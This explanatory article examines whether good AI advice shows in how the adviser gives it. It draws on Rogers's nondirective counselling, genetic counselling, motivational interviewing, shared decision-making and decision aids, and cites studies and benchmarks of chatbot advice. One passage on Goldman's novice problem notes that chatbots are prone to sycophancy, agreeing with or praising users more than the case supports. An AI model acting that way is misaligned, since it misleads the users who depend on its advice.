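# Asking about the user's circumstances and values as a sign of good AI advice

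## Why judge advice by how it is given?

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude whether to change jobs, end a relationship or start a course of treatment. Nobody can check the replies against an answer key, so some researchers instead judge how the adviser gives advice. On this view, a good adviser asks about the person's situation and values, explains the options and the drawbacks of each, and leaves the decision to the person.

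The view is older than chatbots. It comes partly from nondirective counselling, where counsellors help clients reach their own conclusions and avoid telling them what to do. It also comes from shared decision-making in medicine, where clinician and patient compare the options and choose in light of the patient's values.

People often ask AI for personal advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of these requests were about careers.

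A user who asks only "Should I leave my job for a start-up?" has asked an underspecified question, meaning that the best answer depends on details the user has not given. Some of those details are circumstances, which are facts about the person that bear on what they should do, such as savings, health, dependants or a deadline for accepting the offer. Others are values, meaning what the person cares about and how they rank it. Values differ from the answer the user hopes to hear, since someone hoping to be told "go for it" may, on reflection, care most about paying the mortgage.

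An adviser can learn a person's circumstances and values by asking about them, which is called elicitation. A clarifying question is one the chatbot asks before or instead of answering, to get missing information. Even when all the circumstances are known, the choice may still be a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that several options are defensible and the best one depends on the person's values. Two people with the same savings and the same offer could reasonably choose differently.

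### Why the user cannot check the answer

A user who asks how much notice their contract requires can check the answer in the contract. Parts of the start-up question are also factual, such as the salary on offer and the amount of cash the company has left. But what the user should do is a different kind of question. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people hand personal judgments to language models, describes questions of this type as having no agreed ground truth. The answer depends on a changing context, on information that nobody fully has, and on the user's own values.

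Outcomes show whether advice was good only slowly and in part. If a user asks whether to leave a job for a start-up, the start-up may take years to succeed or fail. The user also never learns how the other choice would have gone, so a miserable first year at the start-up does not show that staying would have been better.

An experiment by the economist Steven Levitt illustrates how much work it takes to get around this problem. In *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), people who could not make up their minds let a simulated coin on a website decide. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 for "Should I quit my job?", more than for any other question Levitt classed as important. Two and six months later, he asked participants to rate their happiness from 1 to 10.

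On the important questions, people who had made a change were about a point happier than people who had not. That comparison proves little, because those who made changes also tended to be younger, less educated, poorer and less often married. The coin gets round the problem, since chance alone separates the people who got heads (make the change) from the people who got tails. Write H for happiness, A for making the change (1 if the person made it, 0 if not) and C for the coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The estimated effect of the change is then

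$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{E[H \mid C=1] - E[H \mid C=0]}{E[A \mid C=1] - E[A \mid C=0]}$$

The effect of changing is the average difference in happiness between the heads group and the tails group, divided by how much more often the heads group made the change. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the choice.

At two months, the estimated effect for important decisions was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At six months it was large, about one standard deviation of reported happiness, and quitting a job was among the questions with a clear positive result. The published version, Levitt (2021), adds that people whose coin toss came up in favor of change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

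Someone grading the advice "quit" after two months would therefore have had little evidence. Even the six-month figure is an average over an unusual group, mostly young, educated men who followed Levitt's popular work and were willing to let a coin toss influence them. No participant found out what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

### Outcome, content and process

There are three ways to judge a reply to the start-up question. Suppose the chatbot tells the user to stay put until they have six months' savings. Judging by outcome means waiting to see how the user fares. Judging by content means asking whether six months' savings is a sensible threshold and whether the reasoning is sound. Judging by process means asking how the chatbot arrived at the reply, and in particular whether it found out if the user already has the savings.

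Researchers can apply the outcome standard to groups. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Most discussed health, careers or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of the advised participants said they had followed the advice, yet their well-being was no better than that of the control group. This is valuable evidence about the overall effect of advice given to many people. It is much weaker evidence about a career move, whose results would hardly show within three weeks, and an average effect near zero could hide some excellent advice and some terrible advice.

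Outcomes also depend on luck as well as the quality of the decision. The National Academies' guide *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of poker, where the right play is the one with the best chance of winning, but over many hands it will often lose. Poker players use "resulting" as a disparaging word for judging a play by how the hand came out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Baron and Hershey, found that outcomes influenced participants' ratings of how good a decision had been. Participants also thought that outcomes mattered more to a decision's quality when the outcomes were good.

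Judging advice by its content seems the natural alternative, and it works fairly well when the judge has enough information. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two highly rated human comments on each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline with replies from two OpenAI models. Raters with experience of giving advice, including teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, scored both without knowing their source. They ranked the models' replies above even the top-voted comments.

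The researchers had to devise their own rating items because they found no validated framework for this kind of everyday advice. They had also picked Reddit partly because people who post there give strangers enough context to help. The start-up question comes with no context, so a rater could check the reply "stay until you have six months' savings" for clarity and general good sense, but could not tell whether it suits this user.

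A process marker is a visible feature of how an adviser gives advice, taken as a sign of the advice's quality. Researchers have begun to score chatbots on such markers. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants ask questions when a request lacks crucial information. A reply starts with ten points and loses four if its questions miss the most critical unknown. The benchmark also tests whether assistants hand important decisions (its example is quitting a job) back to users who want the model to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, uses one label for replies that turn users back to their own values ("What matters most to you here?") and another for replies that stress the user's authority ("This is ultimately your decision to make").

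Sturgeon and colleagues describe their benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage readers from treating it as an objective measure of agency. The same caution applies to process scores generally. People usually care about process because they assume that good processes lead to good decisions on average and in the long run. But *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* points out that testing this assumption requires some idea of what a good outcome is, and other scholars have objected to judging decisions without regard to the person's own goals. Process therefore cannot fully replace outcomes, but it is a useful stand-in because the user can observe it when the advice is given.

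### Three claims about a good adviser

The view that good advice shows in how the adviser gives it is really three claims, and they need separate testing. A good adviser:

- (a) asks about the person's circumstances and values;
- (b) sets out the options and their tradeoffs;
- (c) leaves the decision with the person.

Claim (a) is about information. The National Academies' guide lists factual competence and value competence among the marks of a good decision, meaning that the decision should fit the facts and what the decision-maker cares about. An adviser who doesn't know how much the user has saved or how they feel about risk can achieve both only by luck. Asking is supposed to show that the adviser has noticed what information is missing and intends to use it. The adviser might ask the start-up user how long they could live without a salary and what draws them to the new job.

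Claim (b) concerns the adviser's knowledge of the field and honesty about drawbacks. An adviser who can say that the user might negotiate a later start date, or go part-time first, has considered more than whether the user should leave. Setting out tradeoffs also helps the user evaluate the advice. Even a user who can't judge whether leaving is right can judge whether they would accept a lower salary in exchange for a share in the company.

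Claim (c) concerns authority. If the best choice depends on the user's values, the user is the one who is entitled to rank them and has to live with the result. Sturgeon and colleagues connect this with what philosophers call sourcehood, the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. Cheng and colleagues similarly distinguish requests that treat the model as a "decision-maker" that picks a course of action from requests that treat it as a "strategist" that lays out approaches and consequences without selecting one.

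An adviser can satisfy one claim and fail another. A chatbot might ask the user ten good questions and then tell them they must resign on Monday, which meets (a) but fails (c). Or it might ask nothing, give only generalities and say that only the user can decide, which easily meets (c) but helps nobody.

Claim (a) also combines two separate things, whether an assistant asks and whether it uses the answers. Using the answers means tailoring, which is changing the substance of the advice, and not only its wording, to fit the person. If a user reports having three children and no savings but gets the same advice as a single person with a year's salary in the bank, the assistant has not used the answers. Advice that takes account of everything the user said can still be bad if the adviser is wrong about start-ups.

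### Goldman's novice and the appeal of process

The user's difficulty is an example of a general problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman examines in *Experts* (2001). He asks how a novice who has no usable opinions of their own about a subject can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

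Most of these are of little help to the start-up user. Many of the arguments will rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess, such as a claim about how later funding rounds will affect employees' shares. Credentials are weak evidence where nobody has agreed on what counts as good everyday advice. Bias is a concern because chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the case supports, but the user may struggle to spot it.

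A second opinion helps only under a condition that Goldman makes precise. Let X(H) mean that the first adviser believes some hypothesis H, and Y(H) that the second does too. The second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if

$$P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \wedge H) > P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \wedge \neg H)$$

A second adviser's agreement adds evidence for H only if, given that the first adviser believes H, the second is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false. A guru's disciple who repeats whatever the guru believes doesn't meet this condition, and a thousand such disciples add no more than one. If two chatbots learned from much the same text, their agreement about what the user should do may be worth little more than a single opinion.

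Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. A claim that only experts can assess today (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, builds on this with the example of a mechanic. If a car would not start this morning and now does, its owner has evidence of the mechanic's skill without knowing anything about engines. Nguyen calls fields with such tests obvious and fields without them subtle. His own candidates for subtle fields include number theory and abstract painting, but the question "Should I leave my job?" is much like them, because no later event shows whether the advice was good.

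That leaves indirect evidence from how an expert performs. In Goldman's example, one expert in a debate has a rebuttal for every point and the other has none. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can see who is doing better. Superior knowledge is a plausible explanation, so the novice infers that the better performer has more expertise and is therefore more likely to have reached a true conclusion.

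Process markers invite the same inference, and they have an advantage that Goldman's debate lacks. The start-up user may know nothing about company shares, but they do know whether the chatbot asked about their savings, and they know that savings matter. On their own circumstances and values they are the better-informed party. They can see without any expertise that a bare "go for it" rests on a guess. (A chatbot could also avoid the guess without asking, by saying what it would advise with savings and what it would advise without them.)

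Asking the right questions is weaker evidence of good advice than asking none is of bad advice. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, and a chatbot may also ask questions for show. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, goes further and questions whether such indirect signs reliably move novices from doubt to a better justified judgment. Goldman's novice wants a conclusion that is true, but the start-up user needs one that is also right for them, and a chatbot can ask about everything relevant and still weigh the answers badly.

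## What does nondirective counselling show about not telling people what to do?

Nondirective counselling began with the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who set out the method in *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942). According to *Client-Centered Therapy*, a history of the research by Bozarth, Zimring and Tausch, he started from the hypothesis that if counsellors accept, recognize and clarify the feelings clients express, the clients will move from negative to positive feelings, then to insight, and then to positive actions that they initiate themselves.

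In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) told counsellors to refrain from advice, and also from questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. That leaves mainly close listening and "reflection", which means restating the client's feelings in fresh words without approving or disapproving.

Questioning may seem out of place on that list. But Rogers's counsellor does not ask about savings or set out options and their costs. Of the three claims about a good adviser, his early method supports only the claim that the decision should stay with the person. (Many of his successors do ask questions.)

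Suppose a client says, "I've been offered a job at a start-up, and I keep changing my mind." A directive counsellor might ask how much the client has saved, hear that it is four months' rent, and reply, "That's not enough. Stay where you are until you have six." A nondirective counsellor might say instead, "You want it, but something about it frightens you." The client answers, "Not frightened. It's more that I'd be letting my team down." The counsellor says, "So leaving would feel disloyal," and the client starts talking about a manager who once stood by them.

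The nondirective counsellor's first guess was wrong, but it helped because the client corrected it. Rogers gives a similar example in *Empathic*. A man in a group was complaining vaguely about his father, and the group's leader suggested that he might be angry. The man didn't think so. The leader then tried "dissatisfied", which was closer, and "disappointed", which the man agreed with at once. Rogers thought the man was checking each word against something he already felt.

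In the job example, this method brings out a value, loyalty, that a question about savings would have missed. But the counsellor learns about the savings only if the client mentions them, and the client leaves without knowing whether four months' rent is enough.

### Why Rogers expected clients to find better answers

Rogers's main reason was that clients know more about their inner selves than any professional can. He therefore expected the insights clients reached themselves to be more accurate than any a counsellor could give them. He also believed that people have a strong drive towards maturity and independence, and can work out their next steps without guidance if the counsellor makes them feel safe and understood.

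Many therapists said they trusted their clients' strengths, but Rogers thought this trust was usually conditional, like that of a mother who lets her adolescent decide as long as she agrees with the decision. He criticized a psychoanalytic textbook of the time for this. The therapy it described aimed to develop patients' own capacities, but the therapist did the planning and gave directives about daily life, so patients got no chance to use those capacities in the sessions.

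Rogers presented much of this as a discovery, but he was sometimes more cautious. According to a textbook chapter also called *Client-Centered Therapy*, he recommended that novices try to work from the hypothesis that clients have the resources they need. A therapist who drops this hypothesis is free to start influencing a client who seems less competent. Rogers acknowledged that the hypothesis was hardest to hold when clients were acting self-destructively.

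Some early evidence supported Rogers. He and his colleagues were the first to study audio recordings of therapy sessions, and Bozarth and colleagues describe the findings of his group and others. In a 1945 study of 48 interviews from six cases, clients were more likely to state their problems clearly after a nondirective response. A 1950 study found that clients tended to stop exploring their feelings after the counsellor offered an interpretation or structured the conversation, and to continue when the counsellor reflected a feeling.

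These studies only weakly support the idea that clients reach better decisions this way. The samples were tiny, and the 1945 study drew five of its six cases from therapies that had gone well. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a counsellor may offer an interpretation because the client has already run out of things to say. And the researchers measured how clients talked, not how good their decisions were. Early comparisons of results found nondirective therapy about as effective as Adlerian therapy, a rival approach.

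### Did Rogers steer his own clients?

By 1946 Rogers saw traces of "subtle directiveness" in the case of Herbert Bryan, which he had published in his 1942 book. He thought he and his colleagues had since dropped the habit.

Charles Truax, who had worked with Rogers on a large study of therapy for psychosis, tested this in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966). In psychology, reinforcement is a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, as praise may do. Truax took excerpts from recordings of one long, successful case that Rogers handled. Raters scored how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was in each excerpt, and rated the client's statements on nine characteristics, including insight and clarity.

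The two sets of scores were related for five of the nine characteristics. They would have been unrelated if Rogers had responded in the same way to whatever the client said. He tended to respond more favourably when the client showed insight, spoke clearly or used a style of expression like his own. Four of those five characteristics became more common over the course of the therapy. Rogers gave no instructions, but Truax concluded that he was shaping what the client said.

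This single case does not prove that Rogers's responses caused the change. Clients may become clearer as they get better, and it is easier to show empathy to someone whose meaning is plain. The pattern also concerned how the client talked, and Truax did not show that Rogers pushed the client towards any particular decision.

But the same mechanism could easily affect a decision, so an adviser who never says "you should" is not necessarily neutral. A counsellor who becomes livelier whenever the client mentions the start-up, and merely nods when the client mentions their current job, is giving advice of a sort. The client may not notice it, in which case they can't argue with it.

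*What it really means to be non-directive*, published by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, sets out the reply of Rogers's followers. They accept that two people in a relationship always influence each other, but they consider a therapist nondirective if the therapist intends not to use that influence to advance their own agenda for the client. The article also distinguishes "principled" nondirectiveness, a settled attitude of respect for the client, from the "instrumental" kind, a technique the therapist uses when it seems useful.

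Kahn (1999), though sympathetic to Rogers, argues in *A critique of nondirectivity in the person-centered approach* that therapists cannot be consistently nondirective because they cannot avoid personal and theoretical biases. Kahn would rather therapists admit they are fallible and respect the client's autonomy, which lets therapists respond in many more ways.

The reply answers the charge of hypocrisy, because a therapist can influence a client without wanting any particular result. But it makes nondirectiveness much less useful as a process marker, because clients can't observe an intention. BACP notes that no particular set of responses defines the attitude, and that clients may perceive intentions quite different from the ones the therapist has. Therapists' own accounts may not be reliable either. In research that Rogers reviewed, clients and independent judges agreed fairly well about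 how empathic a therapist was, while therapists' ratings of themselves agreed poorly with both.

### Genetic counselling

Genetic counsellors help people decide, for example, whether to take a test for an inherited disease or what to do about a finding in pregnancy. They avoided telling clients what to do partly because geneticists wanted to distance themselves from eugenics. In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenic programmes in Europe and the United States had tried to control who had children.

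*Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (2024) traces the norm to the United States at the end of the 1960s, with wider adoption in the 1980s. Its supporters also wanted to break with paternalistic medicine and were responding to growing recognition of women's reproductive rights. The norm still appears in professional guidelines and in Swiss law.

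Rogers thought that clients would find better answers on their own, but genetic counsellors could defend nondirectiveness even if some clients chose badly, because they thought that certain decisions were not for professionals to make. They also had to give information, since clients can't discover their risk of carrying a mutation by exploring their feelings. In *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, researchers asked Polish clinical geneticists to define nondirectiveness. Of the 31 who answered, 21 mentioned giving the patient full and true information, and 21 mentioned keeping the counsellor's influence out of the decision.

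Susan Michie and colleagues, in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling* (1997), analysed transcripts of 131 recorded consultations. On average, counsellors gave advice about six times per consultation and made evaluative remarks about as often. The consultations were not uniformly nondirective according to the counsellors' reports, the clients' reports or the researchers' ratings. These counts don't show how much the counsellors influenced the main decision, since advice to tell a sister about a result is very different from advice to end a pregnancy. But they suggest that a profession can adopt nondirectiveness as its central principle and still give a good deal of advice.

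The way a counsellor presents information can also steer people. Parents may come away with different impressions if they hear that their child has a one in four chance of having a disease than if they hear that the child has a three in four chance of not having it, though the risk is the same. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* cites such framing effects, and the unequal standing of counsellor and client, among the reasons to doubt that anyone can be fully nondirective.

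Clients have also wanted more guidance than the norm allows. German and Swiss specialists interviewed for *It's a nightmare*, a study of consent to genetic sequencing in children, said that parents often asked, "What would you do?" Some specialists never answered. Others preferred not to but did when parents seemed helpless or were short of time, and some described what other parents had chosen. *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* reports that participants in a training programme considered guidance crucial when they played patients but were reluctant to give it when they played professionals.

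By 2003, many American genetic counsellors wanted to revise the norm of nondirectiveness. Weil, Ormond and colleagues (2006) report on a workshop at the 2003 professional conference in *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling*. Participants argued on both sides, and some supported varying the approach with the client's needs and values and with the clinical situation. One influential proposal was to drop nondirectiveness as the profession's central ideal but keep two of its elements, giving balanced information and not imposing the counsellor's values.

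The Chinese study also suggests a risk in relaxing the nondirective norm too far. One participant said that counsellors sometimes gave "obviously directive suggestions" against raising a child with a disability, because families got so little social support. Parents would want to know about the lack of support, but a counsellor who uses it to tell them whether the child should be born is doing what the norm was meant to prevent.

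### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for helping people change a habit such as heavy drinking. Its practitioners ask a lot of questions, and they have a goal in mind from the start. *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse* (2011), a review of the evidence, calls the method "client-centred, semi-directive".

The counsellor might ask what the client enjoys about drinking, what worries them about it, and what would be different if they cut down, rather than telling them why or how to drink less. When the client says something in favour of change ("I'd be less short with the kids"), the counsellor reflects it back and asks for more. This is close to the selective responding that Truax found in Rogers's sessions, except that practitioners do it deliberately. It is easier to defend when the client has come for help with drinking and shares the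 goal. The same technique would amount to quiet persuasion with the start-up client, who does not yet know which option is better.

Motivational interviewing has been tested in many more trials than Rogers's early work was. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) pooled 93 randomized trials with 22,776 participants. The table shows the effect on substance use in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean motivational interviewing did better.

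| Compared with | Just after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.24 is small. If substance use follows a bell curve, the average person who received motivational interviewing did better than about 59% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

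The comparison with usual treatment matters most here because usual treatment included advising people to stop. Drawing out people's own reasons for change worked about as well as a package that told them to change. The reviewers also found no clear effect on readiness to change, which the method aims to increase. They rated 69 of the 93 trials at high risk of bias and had at most moderate confidence in any result. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* cites an older analysis of 119 studies, which found a small advantage of 0.22 standard deviations over alternative treatments.

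The trials give little reason to think that asking is much more effective than telling, or that it is less effective, at least for drinking and drug use. Someone who prefers to ask out of respect for the client probably loses little effectiveness by doing so.

### Clients who want information as well as reflection

In his 1946 paper, Rogers quotes a young minister who was learning the method and felt troubled when clients asked for a hint. He wondered whether it was right "to leave a person helpless, when you might show him the way out". He answered that counsellors should ask themselves whether they really believe that people can work out their own lives.

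That is a reasonable answer if the client lacks self-understanding, but it doesn't help a client who asks whether employees usually lose their shares when a start-up fails. Rogers's argument from self-knowledge applies well to values and to some circumstances, but it gives an adviser no reason to withhold facts about the outside world. Rogers also had more time with his clients. He mentions a student who made progress in three interviews and a young man who needed thirty, whereas someone consulting a chatbot may send only one message.

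Listening in Rogers's way and giving expert advice can go together. Rogers described an allergist who had people trained in nondirective techniques, but not in medicine, take all his patients' histories. The allergist found these histories more useful to physicians than the ones physicians took, because doctors tended to distort the story with premature judgments. This is only an anecdote, but the division of labour is sensible. The listener finds out what matters to the patient before anyone proposes a treatment, and the physician still treats the allergy.

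An adviser to the start-up client could reflect the worry about disloyalty until the client recognizes it, and then answer the question about shares directly. It is harder to say whether the adviser should also recommend an option when the client asks for one. But an adviser who already leans towards one option does better to say so, because the client can then take that into account.

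## Does shared decision-making lead to better decisions?

Choosing a treatment for breast cancer calls for both the surgeon's knowledge of survival rates and the patient's knowledge of how much she would mind losing a breast. Shared decision-making tries to combine the two. Researchers have tested its main tool, the patient decision aid, in more than 200 trials, so the evidence on it is far better than the evidence on Rogers's early counselling.

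### Four kinds of doctor

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes four ways a doctor might respond to a hypothetical 43-year-old woman whose breast cancer has not spread to her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. Removing only the tumour (a lumpectomy) and then giving radiation would offer her the same chance of survival as removing the whole breast (a mastectomy). It is less clear whether she would benefit from chemotherapy.

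| Model | What the doctor assumes about her values | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | They are the same as the doctor's | Presents lumpectomy, radiation and chemotherapy as the best plan, and has already sent for the radiation specialist |
| Informative | She already knows them | Lists the options, the survival figures and a trial she could join, and recommends nothing |
| Interpretive | They are unclear or in conflict | Talks with her about what she wants, suggests that radiation without chemotherapy fits it, and asks whether that is right |
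| Deliberative | Discussion may change them | Recommends radiation and a chemotherapy trial, partly because the trial would help other women |

The Emanuels thought the informative model unrealistic, because people are often unsure what they want and can change their minds. The interpretive doctor helps patients work out what they want, but a doctor with little time or skill may attribute their own values to the patient. In the example, the doctor tells the woman that she has "too many new preoccupations" for months of chemotherapy, which may be her view or only the doctor's. The doctor does ask, "Do I understand you?", but a frightened patient may simply agree.

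The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model, in which the doctor openly argues for certain values and the patient can reject them. They acknowledged the objection that doctors have no special knowledge of how health should rank against the rest of life. They also accepted that other models suit some situations. In an emergency, a doctor may have to act before consulting the patient. In a walk-in clinic, the informative model may be justified because doctor and patient have no continuing relationship. A chatbot answering a single message from a stranger is in much the same position as the walk-in doctor.

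Many supporters of shared decision-making at the time wanted doctors to supply the facts and patients to supply the values. The Emanuels considered this the informative model under another name. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997) gave a more demanding account, in which doctor and patient both take part, share information, work towards a consensus and agree on the treatment. In *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), they revised this framework to let the approach change during the consultation.

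Requiring agreement is stricter than leaving the decision with the person. A doctor who carries out a patient's choice while thinking it a mistake has respected her authority but hasn't shared the decision. Requiring agreement makes sense in medicine because the doctor has to perform the treatment, but it makes less sense when someone asks whether to join a start-up, since the adviser plays no part in what happens next.

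### The three-talk model

*Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) turned these ideas into three steps a busy clinician could follow. The choice of operation in the Emanuels' example shows how the steps work.

In *choice talk*, the doctor makes sure the patient knows there is a decision to make: "There are two reasonable operations, and which is better for you depends on what matters to you." Some patients find this unsettling, and some at first don't want to take part in the decision.

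In *option talk*, the doctor finds out what the patient already believes and compares the options. Suppose the woman says she wants the whole breast removed "to be safe". The doctor explains that survival is the same either way. A lumpectomy would save most of the breast but require a course of radiation, which she probably wouldn't need after a mastectomy.

In *decision talk*, the doctor asks what matters most to her. Now that she doesn't have to choose between her breast and her life, she says she would like to keep the breast but worries about missing work for radiation so soon after starting a job. They discuss whether her employer would let her change her hours. Another woman with the same cancer might just want the treatment over, and could reasonably choose the mastectomy.

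Elwyn and colleagues describe this as a move from initial preferences to informed ones. The woman's values stayed the same during the conversation, but she learned that a different operation would serve them better. A doctor who had asked only "Which would you prefer?" at the start and followed her answer would have given her an operation she wouldn't have chosen once she understood the options.

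The example also shows that a decision can become preference-sensitive as knowledge improves. The choice looked like a medical question while surgeons believed that mastectomy saved more lives, but after studies found equal survival, it depended on what each woman cared about.

Elwyn and colleagues revised the model in 2017. *From consultation to choice* (2026) describes the new first step as *team talk*, in which the clinician invites the patient into a partnership. According to *Psychosocial barriers and cultural contexts in chemotherapy decision-making* (2025), the clinician now also asks about the patient's goals at this stage, and in decision talk uses professional expertise to guide the patient towards an option that fits. This order seems sensible, because people can usually say what they care about before they know the options, but they can't choose well until they do.

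### Scoring a consultation from a recording

The OPTION scale (short for "observing patient involvement") is the most developed attempt to measure advice by its process. Trained raters listen to a consultation or read a transcript, and score what the clinician does. The researchers in *Shared Decision Making in an Integrated Mental Health and Vocational Rehabilitation Intervention* used a version with 12 items, but a shorter one has five. *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide* (2025), a study of consultations in which clinicians invited patients to join clinical trials, lists them. The clinician:

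1. explains that there are options and that a decision is needed;
2. supports the patient in becoming informed about them;
3. presents the risks and benefits of each and checks that the patient understands;
4. draws out the patient's preferences;
5. brings those preferences into the decision.

Raters give each item a score $x_i$ from 0 (no effort) to 4 (exemplary effort), and rescale the total to run from 0 to 100:

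$$\text{OPTION-5} = 100 \times \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5}{20}$$

The fifth item is useful because it gives credit for using the patient's answers as well as asking for them. But doctors who differ in how much they do this can get the same total. A doctor who explains the options very well but barely asks about preferences might score 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0, which comes to 55. A doctor who does everything moderately well might score 2, 2, 2, 3 and 2, which also comes to 55.

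Raters also need a lot of training to score consistently. In the clinical-trial study, two coders separately scored 20 transcripts, compared results, and wrote a rulebook before they continued. *Psychometric properties of the German version of Observer OPTION5* (Kölker, Topp and colleagues, 2018) tested a translation of the scale on 79 recorded consultations in German primary care.

Researchers also use questionnaires that ask patients or clinicians how far they shared the decision. The answers may not match each other or the raters' scores, even when the raters are consistent. Elwyn and colleagues noted that some clinicians said they were already sharing decisions, while surveys of patients indicated that this was generally not the case. Patients can also overestimate their involvement, because a patient who never hears about an alternative treatment can't notice that the doctor left it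 out.

The link to outcomes is an assumption built into the OPTION scale. *Comparison of audio vs. audio + video*, a study of cancer consultations, describes the scale's five items as "plausible mediating behaviors", meaning things a clinician does that could plausibly lead to a shared decision. None of them measures how the patient fared afterwards. A doctor who patiently explained out-of-date survival figures could still score well. A high score is good evidence that the doctor followed the method, but trials are needed to show whether the method helps patients.

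### What decision aids change

A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out a decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters to them. Clinicians use them to support a consultation, not replace it. The latest Cochrane review of decision aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), found 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions.

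| Outcome | Usual care | With a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | – | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | about 27% | about 52% | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that matches values | about 25% | about 43% | 21 | Moderate |
| Clinician controlled the decision | about 25% | about 18% | 21 | High |
| Regret (0 to 100) | – | no clear difference | 22 | High |

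The percentages follow from two published figures on how often people make choices that match their values. Stacey and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.75, and *Decision Aids for Patients Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions* (Sonoda and Uppugunduri, 2024) gives an absolute difference of 18.6 percentage points. If *p* is the share of people who make such choices under usual care, then 1.75*p* − *p* = 0.186, so *p* is about 25%.

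These are large gains for a leaflet or a video. Consultations took only about a minute and a half longer when clinicians used the aid during the visit, and no longer when patients used it beforehand. Patients also felt better informed and clearer about their own values.

The gains in knowledge are not very surprising, however. "Usual care" could mean general information, material on an unrelated topic or nothing, so some trials compared people who received a careful explanation with people who received none. Researchers also measured most outcomes right after people used the aid, while the facts were fresh.

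The finding on values is the most relevant to whether the advice was good, but also the least certain. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* explains that confidence in it is only moderate because few of the trials contributed results. Even with an aid, more than half of the participants did not make a choice that met the standard.

### How researchers measure a match with values

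The trials that reported this outcome mostly used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which the psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues published in 2001. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, set out how it works for a screening test. People answer eight knowledge questions and rate their attitude to the test on four seven-point items. Researchers then record whether they had the test. Write *K* for the number of correct answers, *A* for the attitude total and *U* for uptake (1 if the person had the test, 0 if not). The person made an informed choice if

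$$K > 4 \;\text{ and }\; \big[(A > 22 \text{ and } U = 1) \;\text{ or }\; (A \le 22 \text{ and } U = 0)\big]$$

A person makes an informed choice if they know enough about the test and their decision to have it or decline it matches their attitude towards it. This measure has an advantage over counting how many people turn up, because declining can also count as a good choice. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* applied the same three criteria to breast screening, so a well-informed woman who disliked the idea and stayed at home was counted as making just as good a choice as one who welcomed it and went.

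The cut-offs are much harder to defend. They are medians, 4 and 22, so they depend on how other people answered. If each attitude item runs from 1 to 7, the total can range from 4 to 28, with a midpoint of 16. A woman who gives every item a 5 scores 20, so she is mildly in favour of the test. But because her score is below the median of 22, her attitude is classed as negative, and if she has the test, her choice is classed as inconsistent with her values.

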